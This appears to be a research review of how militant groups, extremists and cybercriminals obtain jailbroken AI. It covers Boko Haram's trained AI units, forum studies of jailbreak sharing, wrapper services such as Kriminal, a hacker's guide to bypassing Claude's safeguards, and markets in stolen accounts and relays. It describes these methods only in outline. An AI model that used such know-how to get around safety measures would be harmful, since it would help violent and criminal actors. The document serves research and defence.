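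OpenAI told the Washington Examiner that its models are designed to refuse requests about building weapons or facilitating violence, and that it can disable accounts, block related ones and work with the police. Anthropic said it uses automated safeguards, investigators and outside partners, and that "no single company can counter these threats alone". In the quoted replies, neither company confirmed or disputed that Boko Haram had used its models.

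AI companies also told The New York Times that their safeguards had improved significantly since 2024, the year most of the testimony concerns. ASIS International calls that claim debatable. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that its investigators had obtained viable attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Juelich (2026) cites this result alongside her own in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*. The GAO's result shows that current models can still fail badly, but not that the methods Boko Haram's members learned in 2024 still work.

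Those methods probably work less well now. Professional testers need hours to jailbreak the best-defended models, up from minutes in the past. A unit that faced the same change would have to practise more, call its trainers more often or settle for weaker models. Juelich's interviews mostly predate the change, so they cannot show which of these happened.

### How well the theories fit

These interviews match Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory most closely on the role of contact between groups. Suicide bombing spread mainly between groups with ties to an earlier user, and ISWAP's members likewise describe learning from people in the Islamic State. The trainers taught their methods rather than selling them, as one would expect of allied militants who risk little by helping each other.

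Money seems to have mattered little, since laptops and chatbot subscriptions cost far less than most weapons. The Islamic State's network supplied them anyway, perhaps because opening and paying for foreign accounts from a war zone is harder than finding the money.

How much the factions reorganised is harder to judge. Each created a new unit with its own equipment and access rules, which is more than a casual chatbot user has to do. But the unit sat behind the front line and advised the existing chain of command. Commanders kept their authority, including control over who could ask a question.

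One former fighter described a larger change. He said the group had once sent 200 fighters on an attack and lost 60 of them, and that it had learned from AI that sending 20 sometimes made more sense. If that is accurate, the group changed how it fought, which armies often resist doing. But this is one man's explanation, and heavy losses alone could have persuaded a commander to send fewer people.

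Boko Haram's age fits the theory less well. The group is more than twenty years old, and the theory predicts that a movement of that age will be slow. A defender of the theory could count from the 2016 split instead, which makes both factions much younger, or point out that Juelich considers Boko Haram one of the most adaptable armed groups. The second reply is fair if it rests on what the group did before it had AI, such as turning hobby drones into weapons, but circular if it rests on the AI units themselves.

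JAS had AI units, as did its rival ISWAP, but JAS members were trained by contacts outside the Islamic State. The know-how therefore did not depend on ties to that organisation. Contact with trainers mattered for both factions, but no single organisation controlled the supply, so arresting every trainer who visited ISWAP might have left JAS unaffected.

It is also possible that JAS decided to use AI first and then looked for someone to teach it, perhaps because it had heard what ISWAP was doing. In that case, the decision led to its tie to the teacher. The suicide-bombing data leave the same question open, and the interviews do not settle it. To settle it, researchers would need to compare Boko Haram with groups that had no outside teachers. If some of those groups learned just as quickly from free tools and public posts, that would suggest Boko Haram's trainers were convenient but not necessary.

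Former members also gave some evidence about tacit knowledge. "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," one of them told Juelich. She thinks the new element is that users can ask a specific question and get step-by-step instructions, which neither the internet nor an experienced commander offered in the same way. A chatbot may therefore replace some of the dangerous practice through which militants used to learn, but it did not replace all of it, as the motorcyclists still had to rehearse their jump. The member's praise also doesn't establish that the model was accurate, because a user who trusted a wrong answer would say the same until he tried it.

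### How far to trust the testimony

News reports differ on when Juelich did the interviews. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates them to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025. France 24 puts the most recent in mid-2025. Juelich says she conducted interviews in summer 2025 and early 2026, and the Washington Examiner gives the same two years.

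The earlier dates probably come from confusing the dates of the interviews with those of the events they describe. eNCA says that the study covers AI use in 2023 and 2024, and that one militant could speak about 2025. Chow reports AI use throughout 2024 and as recently as mid-2025. Most likely, the interviewees spoke in 2025 and 2026 about events mostly from one to three years before. If so, the evidence for training in 2025 may come from very few witnesses.

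A commander is unlikely to forget that foreigners came to his camp with a projector, or that his men had to bring their questions to him. He is much less able to judge whether a chatbot's advice made a bomb more powerful, because the bomb-makers were also learning from experience and from each other. The interviews are therefore stronger evidence of how the know-how spread than of how much it helped the group.

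All the witnesses had left the movement. People who leave may exaggerate what the group could do, play down their own part, or tell a researcher what they think she wants to hear. They may also differ from those who stayed. Interviewing commanders and technical specialists makes sense for a study of AI use, since they had access to it, but ordinary fighters might have reported that a unit was often useless or that nobody obeyed a rule.

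Juelich interviewed each person about twice on average, so she could check whether a story changed. Members of two rival factions also gave similar accounts, which is better corroboration than agreement between people who attended the same workshop. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews support what his own work had begun to uncover.

The study has no chat logs to check the testimony against. Logs would show what the members asked, which requests the models refused, how good the answers were, and how much jailbreaking took place. Someone who remembers that "the AI helped with explosives" may have used a jailbreak, or may have asked a general question that a chemistry textbook could answer. The AI companies are the most likely to hold such logs, but to find them they would have to link an account to the group.

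Juelich did not measure uplift, meaning how much more the group could do with AI than without it. According to HSToday, she does not claim that AI enabled any attack that would otherwise have been impossible. ASIS International quotes a stronger claim from the report, that several improvements together "enabled complex operations" that no single one could have. Without a measure of uplift, the more cautious account is better supported.

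Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that such interviews are imperfect evidence alone but could become very valuable when combined with what companies and intelligence agencies know. This seems right, particularly for the AI units, because interviews can reveal that several people used one account, while the company's records can show what they asked.

### The dispute over how fast terrorists adopt AI

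Researchers who followed terrorist groups from outside mostly saw slow and shallow use of AI. A June 2025 assessment of African groups by the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET, 2025) found "little sophistication". It cited an April article on ISWAP's use of AI to edit videos and written messages. By then, according to Juelich's interviewees, foreign trainers had been teaching ISWAP for about two years.

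Three months later, a broader survey, Wells's *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (2025), similarly argued that terrorists' adoption of AI was still largely ad hoc and experimental. The Islamic State's Afghan branch had used AI-generated news bulletins to claim attacks in 2024, but this had not become a regular method. Only about 2% of X posts by British far-right groups and personalities in the first five months of 2025 contained AI-generated content. Wells also examined three violent incidents that year in which the perpetrator had used AI or claimed to have. In none of them did AI appear to give the perpetrator an ability that would have been hard to get another way.

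Wells then asked why terrorists had taken up AI much more slowly than organised criminals. He suggested that many terrorists may be content with the methods they have. Lack of money or skill seemed a poor explanation, since many of the tools are free and easy to use. Old and hierarchical leadership might slow some groups, but criminal organisations with similar leadership had still adopted AI.

Juelich replies that earlier assessments underestimated the use of AI because they relied on what was visible online. This is a good answer to part of the case against her, because groups publish their propaganda but hide their planning of attacks. An observer who saw only ISWAP's videos would naturally conclude that it used AI for videos.

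Juelich's study does not settle Wells's claim about terrorists in general, because it covers one movement with an unusual record of innovation and many allies. Wells himself lists a group's relationships, including its chances to learn directly from others, among the factors that affect how quickly it adopts technology. By that standard, ISWAP should adopt technology faster than an isolated cell. Both researchers could be right about the groups they studied.

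Researchers also disagree less about the effects of AI than about its speed. CSIS expects the effects to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", and Glazzard's review for the Combating Terrorism Center found limited evidence of new abilities. In Leiden University's *AI increases the operational capabilities of terrorist groups* (2026), Graig Klein calls AI a "force multiplier" for tactics groups already use. Most of what Juelich's interviewees describe fits this view. They planned raids and built bombs before they had chatbots, and they say they now do both better.

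A unit with subscriptions, trusted staff and a trainer to call is using AI in a more organised way than CSIS or Wells describes. CSIS expects extremists to exploit AI opportunistically as it becomes part of everyday software. Wells similarly warns that more AI in terrorism cases may only reflect the fact that everyone uses it more. An opportunist who meets a refusal may give up or go back to a search engine, but a unit whose job is to get answers has a reason to try again and to remember what worked.

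The Islamic State's rival al-Qaeda has been more cautious. According to *テロ組織はAIをどう使っているのか* ("How Are Terrorist Organisations Using AI?"), an October 2026 Newsweek Japan article by a research fellow at George Washington University, the Islamic State treats AI as a tool for immediate use, while al-Qaeda is preparing for a long contest. Wells also notes that al-Qaeda has tended to put its long-term survival ahead of quick innovation. Pro-al-Qaeda accounts have discussed and promoted generative AI, but he found only isolated examples of al-Qaeda material made with it.

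The contrast fits the idea that older organisations change more slowly, since al-Qaeda is the older of the two. But al-Qaeda could equally be choosing to hold back, because an organisation that expects to fight for decades may not want its members typing plans into an American company's computers. Al-Qaeda was a hub for suicide bombing, so if it now holds back while the Islamic State trains its own affiliates, groups that teach one technique will not always teach the next.

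### Prompt-sharing among online supporters

Supporters who gather online learn in a much less structured way. Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, monitors extremist channels across several ideologies. *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms* (Neves and Klein, 2026) describes what Moonshot saw there.

The clearest case of organised prompt-sharing involves sovereign citizens, who believe that their government's laws do not bind them. On X and Telegram they exchanged prompts and links to conversations, worked out together how to get the answers they wanted, and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Neves recorded these habits among sovereign citizens, although the German broadcaster DW attributed them to extremists in general. Sovereign citizens are interested in chatbots partly for legal arguments against the state, so their habits are poor evidence that jihadists do the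 same.

Neves's findings on jihadists were more tentative. Islamic State supporters on the messaging platform Rocket.Chat discussed and asked for advice on "dark" language models, which sellers offer for criminal use. Some Telegram channels now run a series of lessons on AI for a jihadist audience. The lessons cover encryption, data safety and AI-enabled surveillance, so they seem to focus more on avoiding detection than on jailbreaking.

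These supporters have much less help than ISWAP's commanders had. Someone who asks a question in a chat room may get a useful reply or a joke, or may end up talking to a police informant. Nobody sends them a laptop or promises to help when the next prompt fails. But nobody has to select trainees, and a single post can reach people in many countries on the same day. Online sharing should therefore spread jailbreak recipes to more people than the camps did, but leave those people less skilled.

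Splitting a subscription suggests that money matters more to scattered individuals than to an armed group with sponsors. It also means that several people who may have little to do with each other can look like one user to the provider.

Neves argues that the most sophisticated misuse of AI still comes from cybercriminals, and that extremists increasingly get know-how from them. The two groups share members, especially in the Com, a loose online network that includes hackers as well as groups that blackmail and coerce their victims. Some members of the hacking groups Scattered Spider and LAPSUS$ also belong to violent extremist groups. Unlike the Islamic State's trainers, who were sent, people who belong to both kinds of group can pass know-how between them without anyone sending them.

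Moonshot has seen people active in both cybercriminal and extremist circles advertise AI tools in extremist channels, sometimes as gifts. Most of these tools help users harass people or expose their personal details, so they are better evidence that tools can pass between the two groups than that jailbreaks do. If jailbreaks do spread this way, they should appear first in the forums and chat groups where cybercriminals trade advice.

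## Studies of forums and chat communities

People who swap jailbreaks on forums and in chat groups leave a written record. Researchers can use it to count the people who post prompts, see whether others improve the prompts, and measure how long the prompts take to reach other sites. It is much harder to find out what readers do with them.

### Prompt-sharing in 2023

Shen and colleagues gathered their 1,405 jailbreak prompts from three Reddit communities, six servers on the chat platform Discord, three websites that collect prompts and two public datasets. They identified jailbreaks mainly by the labels users gave their own posts. As a check, three people separately judged a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly about which were jailbreaks.

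To identify versions of the same prompt, the researchers compared every pair by how many characters would have to change to turn one into the other. They linked the pairs that were similar enough, and an algorithm sorted the linked prompts into 131 families.

About 91% of the families had fewer than nine prompts. These small families were shared by an average of two accounts across two sources over 42 days, compared with 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days for the larger families. Shen and colleagues suggest that users copy and rework the prompts that succeed and forget the rest. This is plausible, but part of the difference is due to size alone, because a family with more prompts has more chances to appear in another source or at a later date.

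Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 79% did so only once. But the users of 28 accounts kept improving prompts for more than 100 days and shared an average of nine per account. The user of the busiest account posted 36 prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days and quickly adapted them to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

By a rough estimate from these figures, the 28 persistent accounts, 3.5% of the total, shared about 250 prompts, or at most 18% of the collection. The 632 accounts that posted once could have supplied up to 45%. There was a committed core in 2023, but its members did not write most of the prompts. They may have written the most used ones, but the study did not count how many readers used each prompt. It also could not establish why people wanted the prompts, and many of the 803 accounts may have belonged to hobbyists who enjoyed the puzzle.

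### Secret and open sharing

In 2023 a jailbreak usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first, and reached the prompt-collecting websites an average of 23 days later. The websites' share then grew, and from September they supplied more than three quarters of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected. Shen and colleagues noticed that users of these websites had begun to publish jailbreaks already combined with a model and to promote them in online communities, which was an early form of the wrapper service.

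One family of prompts, which the researchers named "Anarchy", took much longer to spread. It stayed on Discord for 109 days before reaching a website and 142 days before reaching Reddit. The delay was apparently deliberate, because Discord users asked one another not to repost the prompts in public, to avoid detection.

People who hide a prompt get fewer testers, less public credit and less help when it breaks. Secrecy helps them only if the developer would otherwise have found and patched the prompt sooner. The slow spread of the Anarchy prompts does not prove that they worked for longer, and it may be partly because few outsiders wanted them. The researchers found these Discord servers through a public directory, so a developer could have found them too. Any group that hid itself better would be missing from the study.

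The Reddit community r/ChatGPTJailbreak had 13,500 members when Shen's team studied it, but PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that Reddit banned it without warning in December 2025. The ban may have pushed committed members into private groups that are harder to watch.

Jailbreaks also seem to expire much faster. Hughes and colleagues found that, from late 2024, users of cybercrime forums complained that jailbreaks for mainstream models were hard to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. If prompts still took 23 days to reach the websites, most would no longer work by then.

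### How cybercriminals use AI

The complaints come from CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, covering over 15 years. Hughes and colleagues searched it for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt", and kept 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and 10 December 2025.

The researchers first sorted the threads into 122 topics using a topic model, a program that groups texts by their content. Two of them then read and classified about 3,200 threads. These were 300 chosen at random across forums and dates, another 300 from across the topics, and 2,603 that a language model selected because they seemed to discuss AI-assisted coding. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

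The random sample was essential because the threads that the language model picked, though longer and more detailed, would on their own have made AI-assisted coding look far more common than it was. Anyone who judges AI misuse from a collection of striking cases may likewise overestimate how common it is.

AI was a minor topic on these forums. Hughes and colleagues tracked 11 AI-related topics, including jailbreaks, and none drew more than 100 new threads in a month. The true numbers are probably higher, because their topic-sorting program failed to assign a topic to 44% of the threads on boards known to be about AI.

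People who could already write software gained the most from AI because they knew what to ask for and could spot mistakes in the answers. They mostly used chatbots instead of searching the web for error messages or copying code from other sites, which does not require a jailbreak. Beginners often could not tell which part of a program had failed, so they could not ask the model to fix it. Ready-made scripts served them better. When one user posted a guide to disguising malware with an AI model's help, another joked that such work would make threat analysts' jobs easy.

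Jailbroken models do not seem to have taught many beginners to hack. Until late 2024, sellers advertised "dark AI" tools on most of the major forums, but most of the discussion was speculation and requests for free access. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that novices had successfully used the tools to learn or to build working software. They argue that newcomers want to belong to a community and learn from its members, and that trying out dark AI was largely a shared pastime. Many users also resented AI-written posts, because they came to the forums to talk to people.

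A weakness of this argument is that people who join a forum are likely to want company. Someone who learned alone from a chatbot would have little reason to post about it. The finding also concerns learning to hack, whereas someone could learn to jailbreak a model from other people and then rely on the model for everything else, as Boko Haram's commanders seem to have done.

### Evidence that safeguards work

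Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards are enough trouble to keep beginners from misusing AI on a large scale, though determined users can get past them. When jailbreaks for the mainstream models became unreliable, forum users began sharing established jailbreaks for open-weight models, although those models were slower and much less useful.

The researchers also point to people who sold AI-generated fake nude images for about a dollar each in 2023. These people would have had little to sell if anyone could have made a mainstream model produce such images. The researchers suggest tracking the price to measure how well some safeguards work. This is a good idea, but the price would also reflect demand, competition and computing costs, and some customers may have paid just to save time.

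Some of the best available evidence on whether forum users depend on experts comes from how they reacted when a jailbreak stopped working. Many complained, asked for new prompts and turned to weaker models. They seem not to have repaired the jailbreak themselves or gone back to a supplier. This suggests that most had been copying free prompts without learning to make their own or forming a lasting tie to anyone who could.

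The forums were also poor places to learn how to repair jailbreaks. Members requested and shared jailbreaks, but Hughes and colleagues did not find them developing prompts together, as hobbyists who make AI images do. But some users described jailbreaking as a kind of social engineering, or manipulating people into giving up information or access. Many fraudsters already have that skill, so they may need less help with jailbreaks than other beginners do.

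### Doubt and distrust

Anyone can join the forums in the CrimeBB study, so it may have missed the most capable criminals. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) included forums that admit members only by invitation or after strict vetting. The researchers used a security company's search tool to find 12,707 threads from January to July 2025, then kept the 163 most relevant to their question. These contained 2,264 messages from 1,661 contributors on 21 forums.

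Jailbreaking accounted for 12.8% of the themes the researchers recorded. In most of these conversations, members explained general principles or posted complete prompts. They also compared models, and considered DeepSeek easy to jailbreak and Claude difficult. Some shared academic research, and one member linked to a paper on a new jailbreaking method within weeks of its release. This supports the view that criminals often adapt methods others invented.

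Doubts about AI made up another 17.6%. Members complained that it wrote bad code, could not handle complex tasks and filled the forums with worthless posts. Several said the criminal AI tools were scams, or mainstream models with a jailbreak added. Others feared that a seller might have hidden a back door in a tool to take what its users had stolen. Members were also wary of the mainstream companies, and widely believed that OpenAI and Anthropic help the police.

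Later evidence suggests that buyers were right to be suspicious. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) ("Ordinary Neural Networks Sold on the Darknet as 'Hacker AI' for $60–700") describes the leaked code of one such service. The service ran on an ordinary open-weight model instructed to pose as an AI without restrictions. More than 4,000 people had registered, but only about 200 had paid.

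Distrust makes it harder for an unknown seller to find customers, but it may help a seller with a good reputation. Buyers have more reason to trust a prompt from a forum member who has given reliable advice for years than the same prompt from a stranger.

Dupont and colleagues used Rogers's diffusion model and concluded that criminals were still at an early, experimental stage, with expertise limited to a "small core" of innovators. Their evidence that expertise was scarce is stronger than any evidence that other members depended on this core. They rated the technical level of threads, not individuals, and classed 32% as high and 40% as low. They did not trace whether the same few people kept answering everyone else's questions. Contributors wrote an average of only 1.4 of the collected messages each, which looks more like passing conversation than sustained teaching.

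### What the forums leave out

Dupont and colleagues warn that members may keep their most valuable knowledge private and that some posters are undercover analysts. Much criminal discussion also takes place in chat groups that no archive covers fully. *TeleHunt* (2026) describes a search of the messaging platform Telegram that found 3,471 cybercriminal communities, most of them public or only lightly restricted. The search seldom led back to communities it had already found, which suggests that many more exist. Only two communities were mainly for tutorials. The search did not focus on AI, but this suggests that any teaching on Telegram happens mostly in private or in groups with another main purpose.

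Hughes and colleagues reply that if criminals were making large gains in private, someone would have started selling tools or guides on the forums. This argument is strong for methods that many people could use, but weaker for methods known only to a small team that earns more by keeping them secret. The Anarchy prompts leaked only after several months, and a similar delay could hide a recent discovery from any study.

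How much people discuss a method is also a poor guide to how much they use it. In the CrimeBB data, talk about using AI to mass-produce web articles peaked early and then declined steadily. Hughes and colleagues think this may be because the methods had started to work and users no longer needed to discuss them. A decline in talk about jailbreaks could likewise mean that people had given up, or that they had found a reliable method.

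Both studies appeared in early 2026 but used data from 2025 or before, so they don't cover how criminals responded to Claude Fable 5 or other models released later. The finding that beginners gain little may be the first to go out of date. Beginners struggled because they could not correct the models' mistakes, which matters less as models make fewer mistakes. But the finding could still hold if stronger safeguards keep beginners from using the best models.

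### Teachers on an image-abuse forum

The clearest forum evidence about users who teach others comes from a different kind of abuse, using AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) analysed 282,154 posts from June to November 2025 in one long-running discussion on the anonymous message board 4chan. These users mostly wanted to run and customise image models themselves, so they were learning to set up software more than to jailbreak a hosted service.

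Only 1.3% of the posts came from people acting as teachers, who shared guides and answered technical questions. But of the 71 named users who started posting images after taking part in other ways, 40 had interacted with a teacher first. Medeiros and colleagues argue that teachers help turn newcomers into creators.

This may be right, but very active users probably met more people of every kind, including teachers. The researchers do not report how many newcomers met a teacher and never posted an image. They could also follow only users who had chosen a name, who wrote about 4% of the posts.

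Only 0.4% of requests for someone else to make an image succeeded, so newcomers had to learn from the forum's free lessons, pay for an app or give up.

Long-standing members also connected the public discussion to private ones. They wrote 8% of all posts but 34% of those that mentioned Session, an encrypted messaging app. Some said they used it to share images they considered too extreme to post in public, or to reduce their legal risk. Public and private sharing can therefore support each other, with newcomers learning the basics in public before they join a private group.

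### Whether free prompts replace brokers

Free jailbreaks could put brokers out of business or bring them customers. The case of one dark AI service, which left the market soon after its launch, supports the first possibility. Its apparent developers admitted on a forum that anyone could get the same or better results from ChatGPT with a well-known jailbreak.

Free prompts were easy to find but evidently did not meet every need, because some people still offered to pay for help. In May 2025, a member of one forum that Dupont and colleagues studied offered money for a Claude jailbreak. Another member replied that this would be difficult, and recalled that Claude's developer had recently offered $15,000 to $20,000 for one. On a different forum that month, someone offered $120 an hour for help finding and setting up AI tools for illegal questions.

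The jailbreak prompts that people give away may be those that have lost their value. Hughes and colleagues note that people who write hacking scripts often sell them at first, then release them for free once they become less effective. If jailbreak sellers do the same, researchers who collect public prompts will underestimate what paying customers can get.

A free prompt that stops working within a week may serve as advertising for brokers, because its users have seen what a jailbroken model can do and now have a reason to pay for a replacement.

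Recent cases show that free sharing and selling can happen at the same time. Mascellino identifies the seller of the hacking tool built on jailbroken Claude models as a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim. In July 2026, Antipov reported in *Кому Claude, а кому — соучастник* ("Claude to Some, an Accomplice to Others") that other cybercriminals had begun testing and spreading a method for getting past Claude's restrictions. Without sales figures from before and after the method spread, nobody can tell whether Trim lost or gained customers because of it.

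*Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that by September someone on a hacking forum was selling subscriptions to an uncensored AI service as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. The seller evidently expected that some forum users would rather pay than keep looking for free prompts that work.

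## Sellers of jailbreaks and of access to AI models

People who don't want to hunt for free jailbreak prompts can buy a prompt, a wrapper service, or an account or API key for someone else's model, each of which saves them a different part of the work. In principle they could also buy an account meant for vetted security workers, which would have fewer safeguards than usual.

| Product | What the buyer no longer has to do | What the buyer still needs |
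|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Find a recipe | An account, and a new recipe when this one fails |
| Wrapper service | Find and repair recipes, or open an account with the model's developer | Enough knowledge to judge the answers |
| Account or key | Register with the developer or pay full price | A jailbreak for anything the model refuses |
| Account for vetted users | Get past the safeguards that the developer has switched off | A jailbreak for any that remain |

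ReliaQuest, a security company, reviewed criminal forums and found that most people there wanted to get more out of existing AI models rather than build their own, and that a broad market in access to those models had grown up. Buying an ordinary account does not provide a jailbreak, because the account comes with the model's usual safeguards.

Jailbreak prompts are hard to sell because buyers want to see them work before paying, but anyone who has seen the text can copy it. A customer can also resell a prompt the same day, and it may stop working within a week. In June 2026 the threat-intelligence company ZeroFox found someone on a messaging app who claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly every major model but gave no prices. ZeroFox found no offers there for Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which were only days old. 0DIN already had techniques that worked on Fable 5, so jailbreaks for it existed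 even though none were on offer there.

Sellers can avoid these problems by keeping the prompt to themselves and charging people to use it.

### The first wrapper services

*Malla* (Lin et al., 2024), a study from Indiana University, examined 212 malicious services built on language models. It identified eight underlying models and recovered 182 jailbreak prompts. Some operators attached a jailbreak to their customers' requests and sent them to a public API, such as OpenAI's. Others used open-weight models that had no safeguards to begin with. Customers of both kinds of service asked for malware, phishing emails or scam websites through an ordinary web page or the service's own API.

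One service charged 78 cents for 50 messages and another charged $64.98 a month. Both produced working code about two-thirds of the time, but quality varied widely between services. Code that runs can still fail against a defended target.

Sellers continued to work this way after the first services closed. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes two "uncensored" tools offered on a criminal forum. Researchers at the security company Cato Networks concluded that one was Grok with instructions to ignore its safeguards, and that the other ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral.

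### Creators, providers and users

A lawsuit that Microsoft filed in Virginia in December 2024 shows more clearly how such a business divides its work. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* alleges that members of a network the company calls Storm-2139 collected customers' login details exposed in public sources and used them to get into AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. They then allegedly altered what the services would produce and resold the access, with detailed instructions for making harmful content. Much of that content was sexual imagery of celebrities, made without their consent.

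Microsoft first sued ten unidentified people. In February 2025, as Claims Journal (2025) reported, it identified four of them, who were based in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It divides the network into three groups:

- Creators developed the tools that made the abuse possible.
- Providers modified these tools and supplied them to customers, often at several levels of service and price.
- Users made the images.

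The creators and providers were not entirely separate groups. Microsoft calls all four named defendants primary developers of the tools, but its chart lists one as a creator and the other three as providers. Providers who could modify a tool presumably had some skill, whereas users needed only the instructions.

After Microsoft seized one of the network's websites, suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. One message described a relay with more than 3,500 users. The number is doubtful because the sender was trying to incriminate other people, but if it is right, a handful of skilled people made misuse possible for thousands. The network also depended on a supply of stolen logins.

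### Trim's free lesson and his product

Trim, the hacker who built a tool on jailbroken Claude models, began by sharing his methods for free. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) describes his posts on a Russian-language cybercrime forum. He joined the forum in March 2026 and posted a guide to six techniques for getting past the safeguards on Claude Opus. He said his income depended on these techniques. He also suggested other models to try when Claude refused, and told readers that a black-market Claude key cost $4. He said he was sharing the guide because he was new to the forum and wanted to earn trust.

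On 21 June he returned with a scanner that looks for security weaknesses in websites and writes a report in under ten minutes. Claude Opus 4.8 works on the most serious weaknesses, and another model, GLM-5, writes up how to exploit them. The product also includes fourteen other scanning tools, so it is hard to tell how much of its value comes from the jailbreak.

Trim started his business by teaching possible rivals for free, but the lesson also advertised what he sold. He could give away the six techniques with little risk because they were the easiest part of his business to copy, and forum members who learned them all still didn't have the scanner.

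Maor, who works for Cato Networks, describes the scanner as commercially deployed, but there is little evidence of paying customers. Trim offered free access to the first fifty testers and was still looking for partners to help him make money from it. Maor also writes that the forum "validated" the techniques, but his only example is a detailed reply from one member.

Trim said he had adapted his instructions to Claude from a leaked system prompt for Fable 5. A system prompt is hidden text that a developer places before the user's first message. Fable 5 also has trained refusals and filters, and leaking the prompt removes neither. Maor considers the leak a significant escalation because he sees the prompt as the main thing that stops Fable 5 from helping criminals, which overstates its importance. Trim's scanner runs on Opus 4.8, so it is not evidence that he got past Fable 5's safeguards.

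### Kriminal and Luciferus

Kriminal was a more typical wrapper service. It charged from $12.99 to $99 a month, or ten cents a message. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* shows that it used a jailbreak on other companies' models, although its operators advertised it as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API". The code of its website listed Grok as the main engine, with other companies' models for particular tasks. When the researchers asked the tool for its instructions, it returned the whole jailbreak, a single block of text that it added to every request.

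Any customer could presumably have obtained the prompt by asking the same question, so the prompt alone was not much of a trade secret. Subscribers were paying the operators to keep accounts open with several AI companies and to replace the prompt if it stopped working.

ThreatDown, a security company, calls Kriminal one of the most popular tools in the criminal AI market. The site's own counters showed more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, or about eight messages each. At ten cents a message, that would have brought in about $1,840. Unused subscriptions and paid extras, such as background reports on people, could have added to this, but with so few messages per user, most probably tried the free version and left.

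The seller of Luciferus, the uncensored service that appeared on a hacking forum in August 2026, avoided jailbreaks. Markovic reports that the seller advertised a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters, the internal values that a model learns in training. Researchers at the security company Sophos could not verify the claim. They suspected, with low confidence, that the service ran on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

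The forum advertisement listed plans at $35, $55 and $75 a month, while the service's website had different names for the plans and charged between $22 and $47.14. The researchers tried the cheapest plan and asked for a simple program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. They received source code with an explanation in Russian but did not run it, so their test did not show whether the code worked.

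Markovic notes that a service like this should outlast one built on jailbroken ChatGPT or Claude. But its customers could download a similar model for free, so they are paying mainly to avoid setting up and running one themselves.

### Cut-price accounts

Many sellers provide only access and leave the jailbreaking to the customer. Wallstreetcn's *黑客盯上AI“金矿”* ("Hackers Target the AI 'Gold Mine'") relays an interview that John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, gave to the Financial Times. Google's researchers had found sellers offering access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at up to 97% off, which would reduce a $200 monthly subscription to $6. AI companies look for abuse and close accounts, so some sellers also promised a free replacement for a banned account.

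Such a guarantee moves the risk of a ban from the buyer to the seller, and it seems unlikely to be profitable at the lowest prices. A seller who charged $6 for a month and paid $4 for each account, the price Trim quoted for a key, would lose money after replacing one account. The offer makes sense only if the seller gets accounts for almost nothing, bans are rare, or the seller does not intend to keep the promise.

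*Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that average marketplace prices for stolen accounts more than doubled in 2026 as demand rose sharply. They can still be far cheaper than legitimate accounts. Some malware that steals saved passwords now also looks for API keys that coding assistants store on a user's computer.

Thieves also break into companies' cloud accounts and run AI models at the companies' expense, a practice security researchers call LLMjacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) puts the cost to victims in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026) reports that fraudulent charges in some cases passed $100,000 in a single day. Muncaster's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (2026) puts the cost to the worst-affected businesses at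 up to $1 million.

Charges of that size are easy to notice, which limits how long a stolen account can last. A thief who wants to keep one has to use it lightly or take it from a company whose bills are already rising. Hultquist warned that a company that has just introduced AI may think a sudden jump in use is normal.

The people who find access to AI models may not be the ones who sell it. Techzine reports that the security company Pillar uncovered one such campaign using honeypots, which are decoy systems that record attacks. Between December 2025 and January 2026, the decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions, or 972 a day. Pillar linked the campaign to three connected actors, who between them searched the internet for exposed AI systems, checked that the access worked and resold it. None of these jobs requires skill with prompts. Because the count covers only attempts on decoys, it indicates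 how actively the thieves were searching, not how much access they sold.

*Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an automated hacking tool whose buyers supply the model access that a seller would usually provide. They enter stolen keys, set a spending limit and list their targets. The seller hosts no model, and the owners of the keys pay for the attacks. Pogorelec writes that this sidesteps the models' safety training, but a stolen key alone cannot do that, because the model still refuses what it was trained to refuse. The tool must either contain a jailbreak or send requests that look like ordinary security testing.

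### Relays and their customers

A relay reseller gives customers an address to use in their software instead of the developer's. The relay forwards each request to the model through one of its own accounts and sends back the answer, so the developer can see the relay's accounts but not the customers using them.

Most of this trade seems to have little to do with harmful requests. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* explains that people in China cannot use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini directly, because China blocks them or the companies do not offer them there. Okta found that Chinese-language relay services appear to outnumber English-language criminal offers and operate on a much larger scale. Their operators run them as proper businesses and use software to monitor whether they are online.

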